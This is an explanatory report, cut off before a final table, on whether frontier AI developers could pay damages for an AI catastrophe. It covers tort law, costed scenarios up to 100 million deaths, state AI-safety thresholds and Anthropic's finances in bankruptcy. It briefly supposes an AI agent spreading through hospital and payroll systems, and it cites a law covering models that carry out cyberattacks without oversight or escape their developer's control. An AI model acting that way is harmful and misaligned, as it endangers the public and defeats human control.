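# AI catastrophe damages compared with what AI developers could pay

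## What does it mean that a company cannot pay for the harm it causes?

A court can order a company to pay for the harm it does to other people, but the victims can collect only what the company has, plus whatever others pay on its behalf. Most accidents are too small for this limit to matter, but it could matter for developers of frontier AI, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable AI systems. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) lists an engineered virus and an attack on a country's power grid among the dangers. Damages on that scale could exceed what the developer could pay, and perhaps even what its insurers or a government could add. In the 1980s, economists thinking about motorists and nuclear power plants worked out why such a gap is bad for other people as well as the unpaid victims.

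### How a lawsuit turns harm into a bill

Tort law lets an injured person demand money from whoever caused the injury, whether or not the two had a contract. If the victim sues and wins, the court issues a judgment ordering the defendant to pay money, called damages. Compensatory damages cover the victim's losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings and ruined property. A driver who wrecks someone's $20,000 car, for example, owes $20,000. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter misconduct, as when a manufacturer knew of a deadly defect and hid it.

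Whether the defendant owes anything depends on which rule the court applies. Under strict liability, defendants must pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a person who blasts with dynamite and a neighbor who keeps a pet tiger, who must pay if the rubble hits you or the tiger bites you. Under negligence, defendants must pay only if they took less care than the law required. After a car accident, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed so large a car.

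Inability to pay becomes a problem only after victims have won their case. It is separate from gaps in what a company owes, which are also serious. Weil reads current US law as leaving negligence as the only route to liability that is clearly open against AI developers. On that reading, a developer that ran all the customary tests before releasing a model would probably owe nothing if a criminal got around the safeguards. Some harms may never lead to a claim at all; *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) includes election interference and the spread of misinformation in that group.

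Economists care about liability mainly because it affects what people do before anyone gets hurt. In *The Judgment-Proof Society*, Gilles (2006) imagines a homeowner who can spend $90 on clearing snow and ice to remove a 1 percent chance that a visitor slips and suffers a $20,000 injury. The expected harm, or average loss, is $200, so the $90 is well spent. Without tort law, though, the homeowner would pay for the clearing while the visitor bore the expected harm. Liability makes the homeowner responsible for that harm, which gives him a reason to clear the path even if he cares nothing for his visitors. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, who share the benefits of more capable systems with their customers while, as Weil observes, most of the risk falls on outsiders who had no say.

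Now suppose the homeowner has only $5,000 that a court could seize. That is the most he can lose, so his expected bill is $50, and he doesn't clear the snow.

### Being judgment-proof

That homeowner is judgment-proof, meaning that he cannot pay in full the damages for which he is legally liable. Some lawyers use the word only for people who own nothing. The wider sense comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, and most later writers on the subject have kept it.

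In the wider sense, being judgment-proof is a matter of degree, and it depends on the harm as much as on the wealth. In Gilles's illustration, a person with $20,000 can pay for a $10,000 accident, but is 80 percent judgment-proof against a $100,000 judgment and 98 percent against $1 million. Large firms can be judgment-proof too. Shavell points out that a drug with bad side effects, or a food that makes enough people ill, could use up everything a big company owns. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether an AI developer is judgment-proof without specifying the harm. The same company might easily pay for a data breach but be unable to cover even a hundredth of the cost of a pandemic.

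Victims generally cannot recover the shortfall from a company's owners, because limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Someone who bought $1,000 of stock in a company that later owes its victims $10 billion loses the $1,000 but none of her other assets. The rule also protects a parent company that owns shares in a subsidiary. Courts sometimes set the rule aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, and Shavell lists this as a possible remedy. Companies can also arrange to hold fewer assets that a court can reach. Gilles recounts a dispute that began in 1996, when the bankruptcy scholar Lynn LoPucki predicted that large corporations would increasingly escape liability by moving assets among subsidiaries and by similar methods. Other scholars doubted that corporations would bother.

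### Two failures

When a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, it has too little incentive to prevent that harm, and victims aren't fully compensated. Friedman, writing about AI, calls these problems "underdeterrence and undercompensation". Logue (1994), in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*, says they undermine the two goals of tort law, which are to deter accidents and to insure people against their consequences.

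Undercompensation is the easier problem to see. If a person with $30,000 does $100,000 of harm, the victim is left $70,000 short. Victims can be compensated without involving the injurer. Well-informed victims could buy their own insurance against injurers who cannot pay, as some drivers do. Where they don't, Shavell notes, a government can require them to or set up a public fund.

Underdeterrence occurs when the company is deciding what to do, before any harm happens. An injurer with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 accident like a $30,000 one, because he loses $30,000 either way. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, which it would not have built if it stood to lose those billions itself. It may then spend too little on running the plant safely. An AI developer faces similar decisions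 about whether to train or release a system, and how much testing and safeguarding to do if it goes ahead. Weil considers an AI system that kills one million people. Compensating for those deaths would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would be no worse off financially if the system killed ten million.

Compensating victims and giving a company reason to prevent harm are separate problems, and solving the first can make the second worse. In another of Shavell's examples, a utility worth $200 million has to carry $1 billion of liability insurance, which leaves victims much better off if there is an accident. But if the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its staff, and so cannot charge more for bad training, the utility may stop paying for good training. Without insurance, it would at least have had its own $200 million to protect.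 If the insurer can observe precautions and price them, insurance improves both compensation and prevention. Government relief can also weaken the company's incentive to prevent harm, since it can compensate victims fully at no cost to the company.

What follows is mainly about deterrence, partly because compensation can do less as the harm grows. No payment can make up for a million deaths. Weil makes a related point about US nuclear law, which caps what plant operators can owe. He argues that such a cap is defensible only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. For frontier AI, he wants liability to prevent the catastrophe.

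### Where the idea comes from

Summers and Shavell developed the argument about deterrence at about the same time. John Summers set it out in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), a comment in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. Shavell had written a first version of his own paper before Summers's appeared, and published a revised version in 1986. According to Shavell, Summers assumed that nobody sold liability insurance. Shavell added insurance to the analysis and showed that people who cannot pay have little reason to insure, because much of the premium would cover losses they would never have borne. He credits the legal scholar Guido Calabresi with stressing that point in 1970.

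For some time, writers used interchangeable labels for injurers who cannot be caught and injurers who cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. Only the second kind matters here. The basic finding that injurers who cannot pay take too little precaution has held up, with some qualifications. In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) identified conditions under which these injurers take too much precaution, but only when the precautions make an accident less likely, not when they make it less severe.

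Lawyers wrote far more about deterrence than about any other aspect of the problem. In 2005, Gilles searched a legal database and found 392 law review articles that used the term near a form of the word "deter", and nine that used it near "corrective justice", the idea that a wrongdoer should repair the wrong.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wrote that research on AI liability had largely ignored catastrophes, with Weil as the exception. Weil had claimed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. If that is right, ordinary damages leave out most of the harm they are supposed to deter. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, called this an "extreme judgment-proof problem". Weil proposes punitive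 damages after near misses, Trout proposes compulsory government coverage for a fee, and Friedman proposes making the rest of the industry pay what the company responsible cannot. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the same diagnosis to much smaller harms. It considers startups that sell automated legal help to thousands of users, and whose assets might not cover a fraction of the damage from one systematic error.

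Not everyone thinks the problem is central. Trout once did, but by the time he wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he had joined an AI insurance company and changed his mind. He asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, which he took to be about the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. He found that the richest technology companies almost certainly could, while many of the startups plausibly could not. He concluded, to his own surprise, that the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders distort decisions at least as much as the inability to pay. He does not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI or xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

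He is probably right that founders respond to more than their balance sheets. But $20 billion is how much coverage insurers will sell, and a catastrophe could cost far more. For comparison, Friedman cites about $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and an estimated $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. A company that could find $500 billion would have 25 times what Trout's test requires, but it would still be 97 percent judgment-proof by Gilles's measure against a catastrophe as costly as the pandemic, because it could pay only about 3 percent of the damages.

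### From the harm to what is left over

Comparing damages with funds means starting with the size of the harm and subtracting what victims can recover from the company and any parent company, then from its insurers, and then from the government. Victims bear whatever loss remains.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a chain like this for nuclear power in the United States. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes insurers paying roughly the first $500 million after a meltdown and the nuclear industry collectively paying about the next $13 billion, with the government as the backstop for both. The paper recommends a comparable structure for AI catastrophes. Whether the insurers or the company pay first doesn't change the total that victims receive, but it does affect how much of its own money the company has at risk in a moderate accident. For that reason, Trout reports, Weil would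 have insurance begin only when the company's assets have run out.

Outside schemes of this sort, the government has usually not promised to pay anything. Trout argues that it is exposed to the losses anyway, because no government can credibly commit to refusing help after a major disaster. He adds that governments are also judgment-proof against the very worst outcomes, meaning that they could not pay for all the harm.

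Three terms describe how far the chain reaches. The payment ceiling is the most that victims could collect from a developer and everyone who pays on its behalf. The shortfall is the part of a given harm that exceeds the ceiling. The missed share is the fraction of all expected harm that falls in the shortfall, weighted by probability. If *H* is the harm in each possible accident, *p* its probability and *C* the ceiling, then

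missed share = sum of *p* × max(0, *H* − *C*) ÷ sum of *p* × *H*.

As an illustration, suppose a company can pay at most $100 billion and only two accidents are possible in a given year: a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 billion harm, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion harm. The smaller accident adds $100 million of expected harm, all of which the company could pay for. The larger adds $1 billion, but the company would fall $900 billion short, which at odds of 1 in 1,000 is an expected shortfall of $900 million. The company therefore couldn't pay for $900 million of the $1.1 billion in total expected harm, or about 82 percent, even though the larger accident is ten times less likely than the smaller one. So Weil could be right that most of the expected harm is beyond compensation even if catastrophe is improbable.

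The calculation assumes that victims collect up to the ceiling, but they would not for the most extreme harms. If a disaster left no working courts, or no one alive to sue, the effective ceiling would be zero and all of the harm would be shortfall.

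## How large could the damages from an AI catastrophe be?

The damages would depend mostly on how many people died and what value a court or an official put on each death. The US Department of Transportation currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million, so one million deaths would come to $14.2 trillion. A court that counted only the families' lost income might arrive at a tenth of that. Damage to buildings and machines is easier to price, and the costliest hurricanes give a fair idea of how much one disaster can cause.

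### How harm becomes a sum

Courts generally award the cost of repair or the fall in market value for damaged property. Lost output is what people and businesses would have produced without the accident. Property damage and lost output overlap because a factory, for example, is worth what it can earn. An estimate that adds the value of a destroyed factory to all its lost production therefore counts part of the loss twice.

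An injured person's medical bills and lost earnings are easy to document, but their pain is harder to document, and juries decide what it is worth. Officials have to value thousands of injuries at once, so they grade them by severity and value each grade at a fraction of a death. For instance, the federal trucking regulator, FMCSA (2026), converts the rough grades that police record after a crash into a medical severity scale.

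The methods differ most in how they value deaths. In most US states, a wrongful-death claim compensates the people left behind for the support and companionship they have lost, but not for the lost life itself. Suppose a 40-year-old woman would have given her family $60,000 a year for another 25 years. Their financial loss is $1.5 million, or somewhat less once a court allows for the interest they can earn by receiving the money early. A retired man with grown children may have supported nobody, so his family's financial loss could be little more than the cost of the funeral. Juries can often add an amount for lost companionship, within limits that vary by state.

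Officials put a dollar value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The value is the same for a retired man and a 40-year-old. The $14.2 million figure is for analyses in 2025 prices and comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated in March 2026). The department adjusts the figure for inflation and growth in real incomes, and it has risen from $9.1 million for 2012.

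No single figure binds the whole government. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency moved away from such figures for air pollution. It will no longer calculate the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*).

The method used to value deaths affects the damage total more in some disasters than in others. Hurricane Helene killed 219 people in 2024 and did $79.6 billion of damage, according to *2024*, a review of that year's disasters by NOAA, the US weather agency. Valuing those deaths at $14.2 million each would add about $3.1 billion, or 4 percent. In a pandemic, the value assigned to each death can change the total by trillions of dollars.

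### Four scenarios

The table lists four illustrative harms. Scenarios A and B consist mainly of damage to property and business. The figures for scenarios C and D include only deaths, valued at $5 million each, and leave out injuries and lost output.

| Scenario | Harm | Damages | Damages with deaths at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A serious but contained incident | $10 billion | Little change |
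| B | Damage to infrastructure | $150 billion | Little change |
| C | One million deaths | $5 trillion | $14.2 trillion |
| D | 100 million deaths | $500 trillion | $1,420 trillion |

The $5 million figure is deliberately low. It is a round number, about a third of the official value, to allow for courts counting less than officials do. It is not an average of court awards, which depend heavily on the victim's age, earnings and family. A low figure is safer for judging whether anyone could pay, because a higher one would only increase the shortfall. Even at $1 million per death, C would cost $1 trillion.

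Scenario A could be an AI agent spreading through hospital and payroll systems and shutting them down for a week. It would cost about as much as Hurricane Matthew, which did $10.0 billion of damage in 2016, according to NOAA's *Costliest U.S. Tropical Cyclones*.

Scenario B could be an attack on the electricity grid that leaves several states without power and ruins equipment that takes months to replace. Friedman's $125 billion figure for Hurricane Katrina is in 2005 prices. NOAA puts the cost at $200.0 billion in 2024 prices, so B falls between the two. NOAA's totals cover insured and uninsured losses and are meant to capture every cost that would not have arisen without the storm. In a hypothetical scenario from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, software also does damage on this scale, when contagious malware locks companies' data around the world. The insurance market Lloyd's announced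 the scenario in *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*.

For scenario C, the best comparison is Covid-19 in the United States. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, added up four kinds of loss:

| Loss | Cost | How they got there |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | A Congressional Budget Office projection for the next decade |
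| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | 625,000 deaths at $7 million each |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | A 35 percent loss of healthy life for about a million survivors |
| Depression and anxiety | $1.6 trillion | About 80 million people at $20,000 each for a year |

The total of $16.1 trillion was about 90 percent of a year's US output. It was a forecast from October 2020 that optimistically assumed the country would largely contain the virus within a year. Cutler and Summers also chose a cautious value for each death. They noted that $10 million was a common assumption in health and environmental policy, and the Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. Using $11.6 million in their calculation, for both the deaths and the lasting illness, raises the total to about $20.7 trillion. That adds $4.6 trillion for the same number of deaths, which is nearly as much as the whole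 of scenario C.

A cyberattack could cost trillions of dollars without killing anyone. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge centre modeled an attack on a major financial payments system that disrupts business worldwide. They estimated $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years, as a weighted average of three versions of the attack. The mildest version would cost $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion. The average is below scenario C, and the most extreme version equals Cutler and Summers's estimate for Covid-19, although their estimate covers a single country and includes deaths.

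No disaster in living memory matches scenario D. The closest recent one is Covid-19, counted worldwide. *A finance and health collaboration to counter pandemic threats* (Hutubessy, Agarwal and Aryaputri, 2024) cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and an International Monetary Fund projection of $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. At $5 million per death, the deaths come to $75 trillion, and adding the lost output brings the total to about $89 trillion. Scenario D has between six and seven times as many deaths. An engineered virus that was more contagious and more lethal than the Covid-19 virus could plausibly kill that many people.

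The $500 trillion figure shouldn't be taken too literally. It is about four times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. The official method is also unreliable at this scale, because it extrapolates from the small sums people will give up to avoid small risks, and hardly anyone could pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death. Economists often use lower values per life for poorer countries, where people have less to spend on safety, and most deaths in scenario D would probably occur outside the United States. The damages in D would still be too large to pay after accounting for these problems, but any result that depends on whether they are $500 trillion or $200 trillion is fragile.

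### What the law calls catastrophic

Lawmakers have set the threshold for a catastrophe far below these scenarios. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers risks that an AI model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. According to the law's text in AGORA's database entry, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

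Legislators lowered the required number of victims as they drafted and amended these laws, but they kept the $1 billion damage threshold. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 that required more than 100 victims. New York's RAISE Act also started at 100 deaths, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. An amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 lowered the number to match California's 50, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois adopted the same definition in July 2026, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows matching thresholds in all three states.

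Anthropic used the same threshold in a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the draft would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would first have to convince a federal judge. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) mocked the threshold as too high.

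Most of the criticism was about other issues. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft would override the state laws while making a dangerous model hard to stop, partly because the judge would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer and its users. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim describes a change to the language on overriding other laws.

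$1 billion is small compared with the four scenarios. It is a tenth of A, less than 1 percent of B and a five-thousandth of C. Weather does at least that much damage in the United States about ten times a year. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* lists 453 such events between 1980 and September 2026, after adjusting for inflation. Their combined cost was a little over $3.2 trillion, which is less than the damages in scenario C.

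The two parts of the threshold are roughly consistent. At $14.2 million per death, about 70 deaths would amount to $1 billion, which is not far from 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A low threshold is reasonable because the state laws use it to decide which risks developers must assess and which incidents they must report, and it would make little sense to require reports only after a million deaths. The threshold doesn't affect what victims can recover. The New York law expressly gives them no new right to sue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The fines are also tiny compared with the harm. KPMG gives a maximum of $1 million per violation in California, and of $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The statutory definition of a catastrophe therefore covers both harm that a developer could easily pay for and harm 500,000 times larger.

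### Losses that courts leave out

The figures so far mostly measure society's losses. A court would usually award less than that, even if the defendant could afford to pay for all of them.

The biggest omission is likely to be pure economic loss, which is money lost by someone who suffered no injury or property damage. US courts generally refuse to award damages for it in negligence cases. When a gas storage field near Los Angeles leaked for months in 2015 and 2016, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. The businesses sued the gas company, and in 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that they could not recover their lost income. One worry behind the general rule is that liability would have no clear limit, since every business that loses money has suppliers and employees who lose money too.

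There is also an economic argument for excluding financial losses without physical damage from negligence law. If a blackout closes one restaurant and its customers eat at another, the second owner gains what the first loses, and society loses much less than the first owner does. But the Lloyd's estimate of $3.5 trillion already nets out such gains and losses, because it measures the fall in total output. An attack on a payments system would leave shops unable to take cards and factories unable to pay suppliers, but would do little physical damage. Most of the $3.5 trillion would therefore be a real loss to society that negligence law does not charge to anyone.

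SB 53 has a similar gap. Its $1 billion test covers damage to or loss of property. AGORA's text of the law defines property to include intangible property but does not mention lost output. An attack that halted much business but stole and destroyed little might not meet the test, however much it cost the economy.

If someone were legally responsible for a virus that did what Covid-19 did to the United States, the same exclusion would remove much of the cost from their liability. Nearly half of Cutler and Summers's $16.1 trillion is lost output, most of it suffered by people and firms the virus never touched. The $1.6 trillion for depression and anxiety would also be hard to claim, because courts are wary of emotional harm without physical injury. That leaves the deaths and lasting illness, which make up $6.9 trillion, or 43 percent of the total. If each death counts for $5 million instead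 of $7 million, the $6.9 trillion falls to just under $5 trillion.

That is almost exactly the total for scenario C, which is calculated differently. So $5 trillion is a fair guess at the damages for a pandemic like Covid-19, even though the loss to society would be about three times as large. The figures for scenarios A and B are less conservative. They would be close to what a court awards if most of the harm were ruined equipment, but well above it if most were lost business.

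Courts also exclude harm from damages when its cause is too remote. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, along with information that helps other developers catch up. The leading companies respond by carelessly rushing out new products, one of which hurts people. The first company made the injury more likely, but Weil thinks no lawsuit against it would be plausible. It would not be liable for its share of the harm, however much money it had.

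Victims in other countries may also have trouble collecting damages. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, a US judge sent the victims' lawsuits to the Indian courts, and the company settled in 1989 for $470 million. The settlement covered hundreds of thousands of injured people as well as the dead. Weil notes that a judgment against a foreign developer may also be hard to enforce if the developer has few assets in the country where people were hurt, as already happens with many cyberattacks.

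Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe could occur outside the United States. In the Lloyd's payments scenario, the United States loses $1.1 trillion, and other countries lose more than two-thirds of the total. Their share could be even higher in scenario D, though courts might not survive to hear the claims.

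## How much could victims collect from AI developers and their parent companies?

A leading AI developer could pay victims about $200 billion, judging by Anthropic's cash and the investments it could sell quickly. That is more than the damages in scenario B, but only 4 percent of those in scenario C. The stock market values Anthropic at well over $1 trillion, but a catastrophe would probably destroy most of that value before victims could claim it, and other creditors would compete for what remained.

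### What the companies have

Anthropic has published more about its finances than most developers because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Anthropic (2026) announced when the share sales closed that the public offering had raised $91.6 billion and that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. Early reports that the offering raised $81 billion left out extra shares that the banks later bought. Adding these amounts together, Anthropic would have just under $250 billion, before fees and anything it has spent since September.

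The table compares it with six other companies. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | Cash and short-term investments | Debt | Yearly revenue | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $132 billion (September 2026), plus $118 billion from selling shares in November | $6.2 billion (November 2026) | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | $1.9 trillion (November 30, 2026) |
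| OpenAI | — (raised $133 billion from March to November 2026) | — | $50 billion (September 2026) | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Less than $122 billion (June 2026) | — | $58 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | $1.9 trillion (November 18, 2026) |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | $127 billion (December 2025) | $47 billion (December 2025) | $403 billion (2025) | $3.8 trillion (December 2025) |
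| Microsoft | $95 billion (June 2025) | $43 billion (June 2025) | $282 billion (year to June 2025) | $3.7 trillion (June 2025) |
| Meta | $82 billion (December 2025) | $59 billion (December 2025) | $201 billion (2025) | $1.7 trillion (December 2025) |
| Moonshot | $1.4 billion (December 2025) | — | — | $4.3 billion (December 2025) |

OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly. The company raised $122 billion in March and another $11 billion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). It may have spent much of that money. OpenAI has lost more money than it has made because building AI costs so much, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026).

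SpaceX's market value also comes from Ortutay. Its revenue is inferred from one customer, which paid SpaceX $5.0 billion in the third quarter and accounted for 34.5 percent of its sales, according to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. Leaving banks aside, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Anthropic then had $122 billion, so SpaceX, Microsoft and Meta must each have had less than that.

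The other figures for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta come from their annual accounts and share prices at the time. All three have spent heavily on data centers since, partly with borrowed money, so their debts are probably higher now.

Moonshot, a Beijing company that lets anyone download its Kimi models, is far smaller. Its founder told staff at the end of 2025 that the company had more than 10 billion yuan in cash. With ten times as much, it could cover scenario A but less than a tenth of scenario B. American victims might collect very little from Moonshot, since it has few assets in the United States.

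The largest companies could pay more than the cash they hold. Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion in cash in 2025, before spending on data centers, compared with $6.6 billion for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet could therefore pay the damages in scenario B over a few years without selling assets, if its search and advertising business survived. In 2015, BP similarly agreed to spread billions of dollars of payments for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill over as long as 18 years.

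Even if all seven companies pooled their cash, they probably couldn't raise $1 trillion, which is a fifth of the damages in Scenario C.

### Why market value is not money victims can collect

Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, six times the cash it would have after the sale. The rest of the valuation was based on profits investors hoped the company would make.

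Nobody knows what those profits will be, so estimates of the company's worth vary widely. The research firm New Constructs put it as low as $144 billion in October, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). That was little more than the cash Anthropic already had. On November 19, the first day of trading, the opening share price valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. The shares fell as low as $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026). Anthropic's market value rose by nearly $600 billion between that low and that close, although the company received no such sum.

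A catastrophe could end the profits that a developer's share price depends on, because customers might leave or a government might order the company to withdraw its models. The damages would also lower the share price directly, because shareholders receive nothing until the company has paid its victims and other creditors. If a developer's business were still worth $1 trillion after an accident but the company owed $5 trillion, its shares would be almost worthless.

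The company also could not raise the money by issuing new shares. If an investor put in $10 billion, the money would go to the victims, and the investor would own shares in a company that still owed far more than it was worth.

The Californian utility PG&E lost most of its market value this way. In November 2018, one of its power lines started a fire that killed 85 people. Its shares fell from about $48 to about $8 in just over two months, as investors realized that damages from this and earlier fires could reach $30 billion. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It later settled with the victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in shares of the reorganized company.

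The PG&E victims collected part of the company's future profits, so market value is sometimes relevant. But PG&E could keep earning profits because Californians still needed electricity and it still owned the power lines. A developer whose model had killed a million people might have no business left, and so no future profits to share.

The same event could also depress the whole market. American share prices fell by about a third in under five weeks in early 2020, as Covid-19 spread. A developer trying to sell a division or a stake in another company then would get a poor price. AI companies are also unusually exposed to one another. Google owns shares in Anthropic and rents computers to it, and according to Cape Fear Advisors, Bloomberg has reported that Anthropic accounts for a third of SpaceX's recent revenue. A developer's failure could therefore cause trouble for the companies best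 placed to buy its assets.

### Who gets paid in a bankruptcy

A company that cannot pay its debts will usually file for bankruptcy. In the United States, the filing stops most lawsuits against the company, so that the first victims to win in court don't take everything. The bankruptcy process then values the claims and divides the company's property among creditors in a fixed order.

Secured lenders are paid first from the particular property they lent against, known as collateral. If a bank lent $30 billion against data centers that sell for $50 billion, the bank gets $30 billion and the other creditors get the remaining $20 billion. If the data centers sell for only $20 billion, the bank takes all of it and becomes an unsecured creditor for the $10 billion it is still owed.

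The company next pays the costs of the bankruptcy itself, including lawyers and any suppliers who keep the business running, and then certain wages and taxes. Victims share what is left with the other unsecured creditors, such as suppliers with unpaid bills and holders of ordinary bonds. Each gets the same fraction of what the company owes them, whether the claim is for a relative's death or an unpaid bill for computer chips.

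Punitive damages rank even lower in a liquidation, where the company closes and sells everything. Victims collect them only after all ordinary unsecured creditors are paid in full. A large punitive award against a bankrupt developer might therefore add nothing to what victims get.

Lenders would currently take little of Anthropic's money. Its $6.2 billion of debt consists of old interest-free loans from Amazon, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026). The loans were supposed to convert into shares, but that would have taken Amazon past a 12 percent limit on its ownership. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their other contracts. Bankruptcy law generally allows this kind of set-off, so Amazon could recover some of its loans ahead of the victims.

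Anthropic could also borrow more, but probably not after a catastrophe. It had $14.8 billion in unused credit at the end of September. Zinner also describes conditional financing of up to $20 billion more from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google can postpone part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon provides its share only as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic could hardly count on either if it had just lost its customers.

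### What computing suppliers could claim

The suppliers of computing capacity would probably be Anthropic's largest creditors after the victims. Published estimates of how much Anthropic has committed to pay them range from $441 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because the estimates count different things.

The lowest figure for Anthropic's commitments comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which added up seven contracts worth $630 billion and counted only the 70 percent that Anthropic cannot cancel. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimated roughly $800 billion from the first public version of Anthropic's prospectus, which left the official total blank. A week later, Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That total covered purchase commitments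 and leases signed both before and after September 30, nearly all of them for computing. A further amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion fall due over a period running to 2045. About $71 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and about half of the total by the end of 2030. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of the earlier total might never fall due, either because someone can end the contract or because the supplier still needs financing, buildings or permits. But the official total omits another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

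Some of the contracts are also harder to get out of than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion as they deliver computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. Its contracts with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then count on only about $9 billion, which is 90 days of payments at the expected rate of $3.1 billion a month.

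A bankrupt company can abandon contracts, including ones it had no right to cancel, and the supplier then has an unsecured claim for its loss. If Anthropic had promised to pay $10 billion for computing that the supplier could resell for $7 billion, the claim would be about $3 billion. US law also caps landlords' claims for future rent at roughly one to three years' worth, depending on the length of the lease. Companies that leased chips to the bankrupt company can generally take them back.

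Suppliers could therefore claim much less than $900 billion if other customers wanted the capacity. They could claim far more if the catastrophe led governments to restrict large AI models, because the computers would be hard to rent to anyone else.

The next table shows what victims would collect if $200 billion were available for all unsecured creditors. In the middle row, suppliers can claim about a third of the commitments. In the last row, they claim all of the $895.4 billion except the part that may never fall due, with no reduction for resale or for payments due years from now.

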